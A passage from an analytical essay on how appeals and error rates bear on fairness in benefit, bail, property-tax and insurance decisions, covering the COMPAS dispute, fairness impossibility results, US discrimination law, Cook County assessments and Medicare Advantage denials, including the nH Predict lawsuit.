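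Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2017) show in another formal model that a right of appeal can make decisions less accurate overall, because it affects deterrence and the effort of the first decision-maker. Suppose staff take less care because they expect someone to check their work, and the error rate rises from 10% to 14% in both groups. With the filing rates above, 84 errors remain in group A and 118 in group B. Without a right of appeal, each group would have had 100, so in this example the right helps group A and harms group B.

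### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts errors but ignores how long they last. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a report on unemployment benefits by an American workers' advocacy group, points out that claimants who appeal still have to find money for rent, electricity and food in the meantime. If an appeal takes six months and an uncorrected refusal lasts two years, group A loses 1,680 months of benefit to the errors in the table and group B loses 3,168. People who eventually win their appeals account for 240 of group A's months. Appealing is also a burden in itself, and 10 people in group A and 6 in group B bear it without getting their wrong decisions corrected.

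Appeals can correct wrongful refusals but not undeserved awards, because nobody challenges a loan or benefit they should not have received. Appeals can even add undeserved awards. Suppose the system also rightly refuses 1,000 people in each group, and these people appeal at the same rates as those wrongly refused, 50% in group A and 20% in group B. If reviewers mistakenly grant 10% of these appeals, group A gains 50 undeserved awards and group B gains 20.

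These extra appeals also distort the success rate that an agency would publish. Group A now files 550 appeals and wins 90 of them, or 16%. The reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong decisions they see, but a reader of the published rate might conclude that most appeals are groundless or that reviewers are hostile.

### What appeal statistics can show

Suppose an agency makes 100 adverse decisions, people appeal 10 of them, and reviewers reverse 8. If every review is correct, then 8 of the appealed decisions were wrong and 2 were right, but nobody knows how many of the other 90 were wrong. The share of adverse decisions that were wrong could be anything from 8% to 98%.

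If there are n adverse decisions, m appeals and r reversals, the share of decisions that were wrong lies between r/n and (r + n − m)/n. The width of that range is the share of decisions that nobody appealed. If 10 of 100 decisions are appealed and 8 are reversed, an agency can count the reversals against all 100 decisions and call them 92% sound, while a critic can count them against the 10 appeals and call the decisions 80% wrong. The 3.3% and 58.6% that the parties put forward in *Mathews* differ in the same way.

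Comparisons between groups are worse, because the group that files less has the wider range. In the table, the agency sees 40 reversals in group A and 24 in group B, so group A looks worse treated, although group B suffered 50% more errors. Raw numbers of appeals can also mislead. In a laboratory experiment on two methods of assigning pupils to schools, *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) found that participants filed between 6 and 7 appeals over ten rounds under one method and about 4 under the other. But when appeals succeeded only on valid claims, participants with something to appeal did so in 67% of rounds under the first method and 82% under the second. The first method produced more appeals because it gave people more occasions to appeal.

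The lower end of the range is still useful because finding it requires no sample and no theory of who appeals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta about the removal of online posts, proves that the number of reversals cannot exceed the number of wrongful removals, whoever chooses to appeal. Suppose a platform has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, and it reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has broken the promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were not real admissions of error.

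The proof assumes that reviewers apply the same standard to the same evidence as the original decision-maker. This condition is hard to meet in benefit appeals, where claimants often bring new documents. The test can show that decisions are bad, but a low number of reversals does not show that they are good, and an institution can lower that number by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives less protection to groups that appeal less and cannot test for discrimination.

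In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) try to detect unequal harm from individual reports. Their method checks whether a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population. If it is, and the group's ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times the average, then the group is harmed at least β/b times as often as average. For example, if a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and it files at most 25% more reports per harm than average, then it is harmed at least 1.4 times as often as average.

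They tested this on American mortgage data from 2019 by simulating complaints from refused applicants. One version of the test, with β = 1.2, raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 complaints on average, depending on who complained. The groups it flagged had in fact been refused despite healthy finances 1.65 to 1.7 times as often as average. That is encouraging, but in all three simulated complaint patterns the chance of complaining depended only on an applicant's finances, so none included a group that complains less because of language barriers or distrust.

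In the table, group B files 30 of the 80 challenges to wrong decisions, or 37.5%, although it makes up half the population. Group A files the other 62.5%, which is 1.25 times its share of the population. An analyst who assumed that both groups were equally likely to challenge a wrong decision would flag group A.

Even good reports achieve little unless someone looks for patterns in them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts two American databases. In one, officials continually monitor reports of vaccine side effects for signs of a wider problem. The other holds complaints to the consumer finance regulator, which forwards them to the companies concerned. The companies must reply, but the paper cites no known further enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints.

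A random audit can measure wrongful decisions without relying on who appeals. The U.S. Department of Labor has states draw weekly random samples of paid and denied unemployment insurance claims, which investigators re-examine. The department began auditing payments in 1987, with a particular interest in overpayments. The audits did not cover denials until a five-state pilot in 1997–98, which Woodbury and Vroman describe in *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*. According to NELP, between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over the past ten years, which is far more informative than a range of 8% to 98%. A random sample of 400 denials from each group would measure an error share of around 15% to within about 3.5 percentage points, however few people appealed.

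### Retraining on appeal outcomes

An agency might retrain its model on its past decisions after correcting those that reviewers reversed. In the example, the corrected data would still label 60 entitled people in group A and 126 in group B as not entitled. If these people share a trait, such as irregular wages, the new model can learn that people with that trait do not qualify.

As a crude simplification, suppose each new model repeats exactly the errors left in its data, and filing and reversal rates stay the same. After three rounds, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.2% in group A and from 15% to 8.9% in group B. Both groups gain, but group B's error rate rises from 1.5 times group A's to 4.1 times. Real models could do better or worse. Scattered mistakes tend to average out in training, and a correction won by someone in group A also helps people in group B if the same fault affected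 both. But if a fault affects mainly group B, few appeals will reveal it.

Lenders have a related difficulty, known as selective labels, because they learn whether an applicant would repay only if they grant the loan. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that models simply refit to this one-sided data learn less well than they could. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, examine how this affects fairness measures. One common measure compares, across groups, the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. Among accepted applicants that share is always 100%, so a lender that looks only at them will find perfect equality even if it refuses people unfairly.

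A lender can fill in the missing outcomes by predicting whether refused applicants would have repaid, but this biases its estimate of each group's repayment rate by the group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among those rejected. Suppose the predictions understate repayment among refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the lender rejects 20% of group A and 50% of group B. Its estimate of the repayment rate will then be 2 points too low for group A and 5 points too low for group B, which creates a false difference of 3 points even though the predictions were equally inaccurate for both groups.

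Their model does not include appeals, but a successful appeal would reveal one of the missing outcomes, because the lender would then make the loan and see whether the borrower repaid. If group A files more appeals, most of this new information would be about group A.

Valdrighi and colleagues respond by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, and by having the algorithm accept some people it would otherwise refuse. In partly simulated settings, this performed nearly as well as a system with access to every true outcome. The weighting could be adapted to appeals by dividing each group's reversals by its filing rate. The 40 reversals in group A would then count as 80 and the 24 in group B as 120, which restores the true ratio of 1.5. This works only if the wronged people who file resemble those who don't. The agency would also need to know the filing rate,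 which it can't calculate from appeal records because they omit the wronged people who never appealed. It could estimate how many such people there are by auditing a random sample of unchallenged decisions, which would also provide correct labels for some of them.

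## Are unequal error rates a failure of fair procedure?

Appeals can widen or narrow a gap in error rates between groups, but the gap usually begins with the first decision. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a gap is unfair in itself, and much of their argument since 2016 has been about one American program.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of a new arrest, and some judges consult it when they decide on bail. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. It treated scores of 5 or more as high risk. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reproduces the error rates it found:

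| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: high risk, among people with no new arrest | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate: low risk, among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased against black defendants, although race was not one of the program's inputs. Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. The scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again. Both sides had their basic facts right. As Hellman (2020) explains in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Northpointe checked how often people with a given score were arrested again, whereas ProPublica checked how the program had scored people who were later arrested and people who were not.

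The table shows error rates for labels, not for judges' decisions, because a defendant with a high score is not necessarily detained. The data also record arrests, not reoffending itself. If the police are more likely to arrest black people who reoffend than white people who do, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate the danger that black defendants pose.

### Why a calibrated score makes unequal errors

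Suppose a tool gives each person in two groups of 100 either a high or a low score. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 30% of people with a low score are later arrested again, so the tool is calibrated. The base rates below, 51% and 39%, are those of black and white defendants in Broward County. The other figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 70 (42 with a new arrest, 28 without) | 30 (18 with, 12 without) |
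| Low score | 30 (9 with, 21 without) | 70 (21 with, 49 without) |
| False positive rate | 28 of 49 (57%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 9 of 51 (18%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but more people in group A receive one, so group A has more false positives. Group A also has fewer people with no new arrest, so its false positives are divided by a smaller number, which raises its false positive rate further.

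Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 that this is unavoidable. Let p be the base rate and v the share of high scores that come true. Out of n people, p × n have a new arrest, and the tool catches a fraction (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct high score there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ones by the (1 − p) × n people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

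FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR).

The first term is 1.04 in group A and 0.64 in group B. If v and FNR are the same in both groups, group A's false positive rate must be 1.6 times group B's. The only exception is a degenerate tool, such as one that makes no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with any number of levels. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who have the predicted property get the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. In the example, people with no new arrest have an average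 score of 47% in group A and 36% in group B, so the third condition fails. The result applies equally to a judge who estimates risks in her head.

An agency could still equalize the false positive rates at 20% by releasing about two-thirds of the high scorers in group A and none in group B. But it would then treat people with the same 60% risk differently according to their group, and group A's false negative rate would rise from 18% to 72%.

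Philosophers have looked for a condition weaker than calibration that keeps its purpose but doesn't conflict with equalized odds. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, ruled out one candidate, base rate tracking. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, found another, called spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds. The severity of the conflict therefore depends partly on how much one demands of calibration.

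### Do unequal error rates wrong anyone?

Hellman argues that calibration helps a decision-maker know what to believe, while fairness mostly concerns what to do. A doctor may treat a baby for rabies even when she thinks infection is very unlikely, because a missed case is fatal. Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. If an institution tolerates many false positives in one group to avoid false negatives, and does the opposite in another group, it seems to care about their members differently. In the example above, the false positive rate is 3.2 times the false negative rate in group A and 0.4 times in group B.

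Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead, because a single rule applied to everyone will produce different ratios if one group contains more people who look risky. She treats the disparity as a reason to investigate whether the data are inaccurate, as arrest records often are, or accurate but the result of an earlier injustice. If childhood abuse predicts reoffending, a parole board that counts it against a prisoner adds to a wrong he has already suffered. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* argues more generally for treating statistical criteria as evidence of bias rather than as necessary or sufficient conditions of fairness.

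Others give equal error rates a larger role. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019), in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, hold that people who are equal in whatever justifies an unequal outcome should have equal statistical prospects. If low risk entitles a defendant to release, low-risk defendants in every group should have the same chance of release.

The most careful defence of equalized odds as a requirement of procedural fairness has a similar structure. It classes defendants by their actual risk of reoffending at the time of the decision, not by whether they later reoffend. Someone who had an even chance of reoffending but did not is therefore in a different class from someone who was never likely to. The argument for equal treatment within a class is that disadvantage produces misleading evidence. A peaceful person from an area with few jobs may have a patchy work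 history and be scored as dangerous, while an equally peaceful person from a rich suburb is not. Nobody can observe a person's actual risk, so a court could never be sure that it had met this standard.

Long rejects equal false positive rates even as an ideal. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course and whose B grades are right 80% of the time in both. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 and to 4 of the 10 in section 2, so the error rates are 10% and 40%. A student in section 2 with an undeserved B complains that he would have been safer in section 1. Long answers that he would not, because the teacher would have graded the same paper by the same standard. If the student has no reason to wish that he belonged to the other section, he has no complaint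 of unfairness between sections. (In Long's figures an A is right 90% of the time in section 1 and 60% in section 2, so the grading isn't fully calibrated, but it is easy to find numbers that fix this.)

Patty and Penn proved that equalized odds is exactly what stops people from wishing to be in the other group. Long's example leads to a different conclusion because it makes a different assumption about switching groups. Patty and Penn's applicant takes on the other group's error rates, while Long's student keeps the same paper. Which assumption fits a real case depends on whether belonging to the group affects the evidence. Being in section 2 doesn't make a good paper look worse, but growing up in a heavily policed neighbourhood may well make a law-abiding person's record look worse, so Long's example is a poor guide to cases like that.

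His second argument is harder to answer. If officials used COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of arrest, equal false positive rates would require a stricter cut-off for black defendants, who would receive less help than equally needy white defendants. It is hard to see why fairness would favour that, even a little.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give a medical example in which equalizing error rates harms members of both groups. They trained a model to predict diabetes from survey data on 18,000 American adults and assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. With that cut-off for everyone, the model misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would equalize both rates at 0.7%. But white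 patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% would then be screened even though the drawbacks outweigh the benefits for them, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss tests they need.

The arithmetic is convincing, but diabetes is an easy case. A laboratory can establish who has the disease, and a missed test plausibly harms an Asian patient about as much as a white one. Neither condition holds for bail. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, acknowledge that detaining black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white ones, which could justify separate thresholds. Long agrees, but insists that the reason would be the harm the errors do, not their frequency. As a compromise, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimising a weighted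 total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other, though someone still has to choose the weights and the tolerance.

### The question before the comparison

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks this debate has crowded out a more basic question, which is whether jailing people before trial because of a forecast would have been just even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. He points to a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime. Respondents valued their liberty so highly that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to detain.

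Hiring software raises the same problem. Journalists found that one product, which rated applicants from videos, gave much higher scores to the same video after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Such a tool could have identical error rates for every group and still treat all applicants arbitrarily. A model's error rates also don't reliably show how its use affects people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, mainly because judges in white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties.

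Narayanan counts the lack of explanations and appeals as a separate cause of harm, and says it has been much harder to get institutions to provide them than to fix statistical disparities. Appeals need staff, and institutions often automate to save on staff. He is right that equal error rates cannot justify a decision that nobody should be making. But comparing groups is the only way to find some faults, like the DWP model's poor record with older claimants.

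### What the possibility of correction changes

If anyone with a wrong high-risk label could have it removed quickly, and reviewers corrected 80% of COMPAS's false positives in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 9.0% for black defendants and 4.7% for white defendants. The disparity would matter less, because the gap would shrink from 21 percentage points to 4 and far fewer people of either race would suffer from a wrong label, but the ratio between the rates would still be 1.9.

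But a defendant cannot prove that she will stay out of trouble next year, just as a refused borrower cannot prove that she would have repaid. An appeal therefore offers little against a pure forecast, which strengthens the case for asking Narayanan's question first.

Unequal access to correction matters even if Long is right about error rates. If the teacher in his example regraded any paper on request, but only at an hour when section 2 had another class, the student with the undeserved B would have good reason to wish he were in section 1. Long's argument would then no longer rule out the student's complaint.

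It also affects where the threshold should be. Let f be the harm of refusing a benefit to someone entitled to it, and m the harm of paying someone who isn't. If p is the probability that a claimant is not entitled, refusing her has an expected harm of (1 − p) × f and paying her an expected harm of p × m. On the simple model that Long uses, an agency should refuse only if

p > f/(f + m).

If f is four times m, the threshold is 80%. Appeals reduce the expected harm of a refusal because they reverse some of the wrongful ones. With the filing and reversal rates in the earlier example of benefit claimants, they reverse 40% of wrongful refusals in group A and 16% in group B. If a reversed refusal did no harm, the right thresholds would be 71% for group A and 77% for group B. An agency that used 71% for everyone would treat group B as though its members could appeal as easily as group A's. To avoid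 this, it could set separate thresholds, which may be illegal, or make appeals equally accessible.

Unequal error rates alone are therefore weak evidence that a procedure is unfair. If people cannot realistically correct errors, the procedure is unfair to them even if errors are equally common in every group. If correcting errors is harder for one group, its members can also object to discrimination. American law treats these objections as separate claims.

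### What a claimant must prove

A person making a due process claim must show that a government deprived her of life, liberty or property and that the procedure was inadequate under the *Mathews* factors. She does not have to show that officials meant harm, that another group fared better, or that the decision was wrong. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that pupils suspended without a proper hearing could recover a token sum even if the suspensions were justified.

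Equal protection, which also binds only governments, requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., failed a written test far more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this racially unequal effect was not enough on its own. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, it added that officials must have chosen a policy because of its effect on a group, not in spite of it. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), it upheld a death sentence despite a statistical study of racial disparities in Georgia, because the study did not prove a discriminatory purpose in McCleskey's own case. On these precedents, ProPublica's figures alone would not be enough to win an equal protection case.

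A government that uses race to reduce a disparity, by contrast, invites strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law, so setting separate thresholds by race is very risky. Hellman argues that some uses of race inside a model are still lawful. If unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones, a model could use race to determine when housing is relevant. Ignoring race can also cause harm. In the diabetes study, a model that ignored race failed to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients, all of whom could have expected to benefit.

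Disparate impact claims require no proof of discriminatory purpose and can be brought against private firms, but they exist only where a statute creates them, as in employment and housing. Under Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, the claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less effect on her group. For housing, the Supreme Court stressed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the claimant must prove "robust causality" between the policy and the disparity, as Xiang notes in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*.

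The disparity in such a case is usually in selection rates, not error rates. A common rough test is whether one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's, although, as *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out, this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 60 of them qualified, and an employer hires 50 from each. In the first group, 48 of those hired are qualified, and in the second, only 36 are. The employer has rejected 20% of the qualified applicants in the first group and 40% in the second, but the test shows no disparity because the selection rates are identical.

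Companies can also be reluctant to look for such differences. Xiang reports that many avoid collecting data on race or using it to correct a model because they fear liability for doing so. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed to protect landlords and lenders from disparate impact claims over algorithms that do not use protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. It dropped that provision from the final rule in 2020. The proposal was a bad idea because, as the diabetes results show, a model that leaves race out can be less accurate for minorities.

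### The federal position on disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, then stopped pursuing such cases. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Title VII expressly provides for disparate impact claims, and *Inclusive Communities* remains the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act. Private claimants can therefore still sue under both statutes, though they have to gather and pay for the statistical evidence themselves.

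People who depend on public benefits are in a weaker position. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most state benefit schemes. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English, the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI regulations against disparate impact. Only the government could enforce them, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. If a state published its appeal forms only in English, a claimant who could not read them would probably do better to bring a due process claim for inadequate notice.

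## Who contests decisions, and who wins?

Institutions rarely publish even two of the three rates that determine how many errors remain after appeals. The best American evidence comes from property tax, health insurance and income tax audits.

### Property tax

A local assessor estimates the value of every home, and the owner's tax bill is proportional to the estimate. Property assessment is a good setting for research because when a home sells, the price shows roughly what the assessment should have been.

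Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, found that Black and Hispanic residents pay 10–13% more property tax than other residents of the same jurisdiction for the same public services. On a bill that should be $3,000, that is an extra $300 to $390 a year. Just over half of the gap arises between neighbourhoods, because assessments reflect neighbourhood characteristics less than market prices do. For example, if a busy road lowers the price of nearby homes but the assessor ignores the road, the owners of those homes pay too much tax.

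An earlier version of *The Assessment Gap*, which used data on 118 million homes, identified appeals as a second cause of the racial gap in assessments. Appeal rates and outcomes differed by race, which made minority residents' assessments grow faster. On this evidence, appeals widen the gap that the assessor creates.

Until 2018, Cook County, Illinois, valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted the results by hand without documenting their changes. The regressions pulled every estimate towards the middle of the township's range, so cheap homes were valued too high and expensive ones too low. The county replaced them with a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees and uses much more detailed location data. In Chicago, which got the new values in 2021, the average error fell from 40% to 28%. Liu estimates that the assessment of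 a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home. If the whole change came from a lower assessment of the cheaper home, its owner would save about $660 a year.

Owners can appeal first to the assessor and then to a Board of Review, whose figure determines the tax bill. Liu analysed 3.7 million annual records of homes from 2021 to 2024, including 497,908 appeals to the assessor. In the table, the third column compares a home with one assessed at 2.7 times its value, and the last compares a neighbourhood where everyone is Black or Hispanic with one where nobody is. Each comparison holds the other variable constant, along with the township, year and type of property.

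| | Average | Higher-value home | All-minority neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner appealed | 13.4% | +6.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Appellant hired a representative | 61.9% | no clear difference | −12.4 points |
| Appellant ended with a lower value | 50.4% | +22.9 points | +7.7 points |
| Average reduction among appellants | 4.6% | +3.0 points | +2.1 points |

Owners of expensive homes have more reason to appeal because they save more money for the same effort. At Chicago's tax rate of about 1.7%, a 5% reduction saves roughly $170 a year on a $200,000 home and $850 on a $1 million home, and the form takes as long to fill in for either. These larger savings cannot explain the difference between neighbourhoods, because the homes being compared have the same assessed value.

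Two things could explain why owners in minority neighbourhoods appeal less often. Appealing may be harder there, where fewer appellants have a representative, so only owners with strong cases bother. That would also explain why they win more often. Or these owners may have had less to complain about. Before the reform, a home in a minority neighbourhood tended to have a lower assessment than a home elsewhere that sold for the same price, because the old system pooled it with cheaper homes nearby. (Minority owners could still be over-assessed on the whole, since they own more of the cheap homes that the county overvalued.) Liu suggests that owners may appeal when an over-assessment is conspicuous, but cannot test this because the appeals analysis does not identify which of the owners who did not appeal had been over-assessed. The 13.4% is therefore a share of all owners, and the filing rate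 among over-assessed owners could be quite different.

The effect of appeals was too small to undo the reform's gain. Counting homes whose owners never appealed, appeals reduced the assessment of the more expensive of two homes by about 0.9 percentage points more than that of the cheaper one, whereas the new model had shifted their relative assessments by 19%. Appeals had also favoured expensive homes before the reform, so they could have cancelled the improvement only by favouring those homes much more strongly.

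Minority neighbourhoods have a lower rate of appeals but larger reductions, and these nearly cancel out, so two neighbourhoods can get about the same total relief even though fewer owners in one of them get any. If the averages in the table describe a neighbourhood with no minority residents, appeals there would cut assessments by 0.61% overall (13.4% of owners times an average reduction of 4.6%). In an all-minority neighbourhood the figure would be 0.53% (8.0% times 6.6%), a difference too small for Liu's data to distinguish from zero. But the share of owners who appeal to the assessor and win something would be 6.8% in the neighbourhood with no minority residents and 4.6% in the all-minority one.

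The reform itself gets most of the credit in Chicago, and it helped people who would never have filed an appeal. The statistical uncertainty in that evidence is hard to judge because the county introduced the model in only three large areas. In the suburbs, the same model did not reduce the over-assessment of cheaper homes. Prices in the cheapest southern suburbs had nearly doubled before 2023, and the model based its values on those prices just as the boom stalled, so its values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest. The county revises values only every three years, so owners there had to appeal or overpay until the next revision.

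### Health insurance

More than half of the people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people, now get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. These insurers require advance approval, known as prior authorization, for many expensive services. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

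About 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, were reversed, while some 3.6 million went unchallenged. Nobody knows how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong, and some of the reversals may have happened only because the first request lacked a document.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the latest figures. In 2025, six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so they don't establish that appeals became less successful. They also don't show whether more people appealed. A federal rule now makes insurers publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

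Success rates were lower in two other kinds of insurance that KFF examined: 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. One reason may be that failed Medicare Advantage appeals go automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives insurers a reason to review appeals carefully themselves. The other two kinds have no automatic outside medical review. If so, the success rate partly reflects pressure on the insurer, and two insurers with equally accurate first decisions could report very different rates.

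The averages also hide large differences between services. The inspector general of the federal health department examined requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers decided in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the results together:

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
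|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy to people recovering from illness or surgery. Appeals of nursing-facility denials succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 36% for long-term care hospitals, but patients appealed nursing-facility denials less often. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all denials reversed on appeal, which was about 17% for nursing facilities and 13% for each of the other two categories.

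HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* treats the 95% overturn rate as a sign that insurers initially denied some people necessary care, and raises concern about the denials that nobody appealed. KFF offers another possible explanation. An insurer that loses before the independent reviewer risks a lower quality rating, so it may concede appeals it might have won. If so, the 95% overstates how many of the appealed denials were wrong. But the insurer would also have little to lose from a doubtful denial, because it can expect most patients to accept it and can concede to those who appeal. Under either explanation, the outcome depends heavily on whether the patient appeals.

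The inspector general does report one difference between groups of patients. Insurers denied 40% of requests for this level of care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Many of those residents will need somebody else to file for them. An example from the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) suggests that such help can be very effective. The head of a nursing-home trade association said that he had helped residents of his own chain appeal to continue their stays up to 12 times, and that they won every time. He has a financial interest in longer stays, and his residents are not a random sample. Still, if a resident had to win 12 times, the earlier wins did not stop the insurer from trying to end the stay again.

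### Which denials did software make?

None of these statistics separates automated denials from the rest. An insurer might use software to check a form, recommend a denial or issue one, and it does not have to report which. The dispute over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, illustrates how hard it is to find out what role the software played.

The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care she will need. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, families of patients allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

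The 90% error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict comes from the complaint in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). If both numbers are right, they are damning evidence about access to appeals, but they can't establish the tool's error rate because they cover the outcomes of only roughly one case in 500.

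The inspector general's figures give weaker independent support to the Lokken estate's complaint than they seem to, because they cover requests to enter a facility, whereas the estate complains of care that ended too early. In June 2024, NaviHealth handled half of all nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of NaviHealth's denials on appeal. NaviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth gave the court evidence that it does not use nH Predict for either, and the plaintiffs had none to the contrary. NaviHealth's high denial rates must therefore have causes other than nH Predict, at least in those settings.

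A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The tool may have contributed, but UnitedHealth adopted it together with the contractor, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone. Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If staff worked under that target, the prediction would have determined most decisions even if a person made each final one. UnitedHealth's health services arm, Optum, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions.

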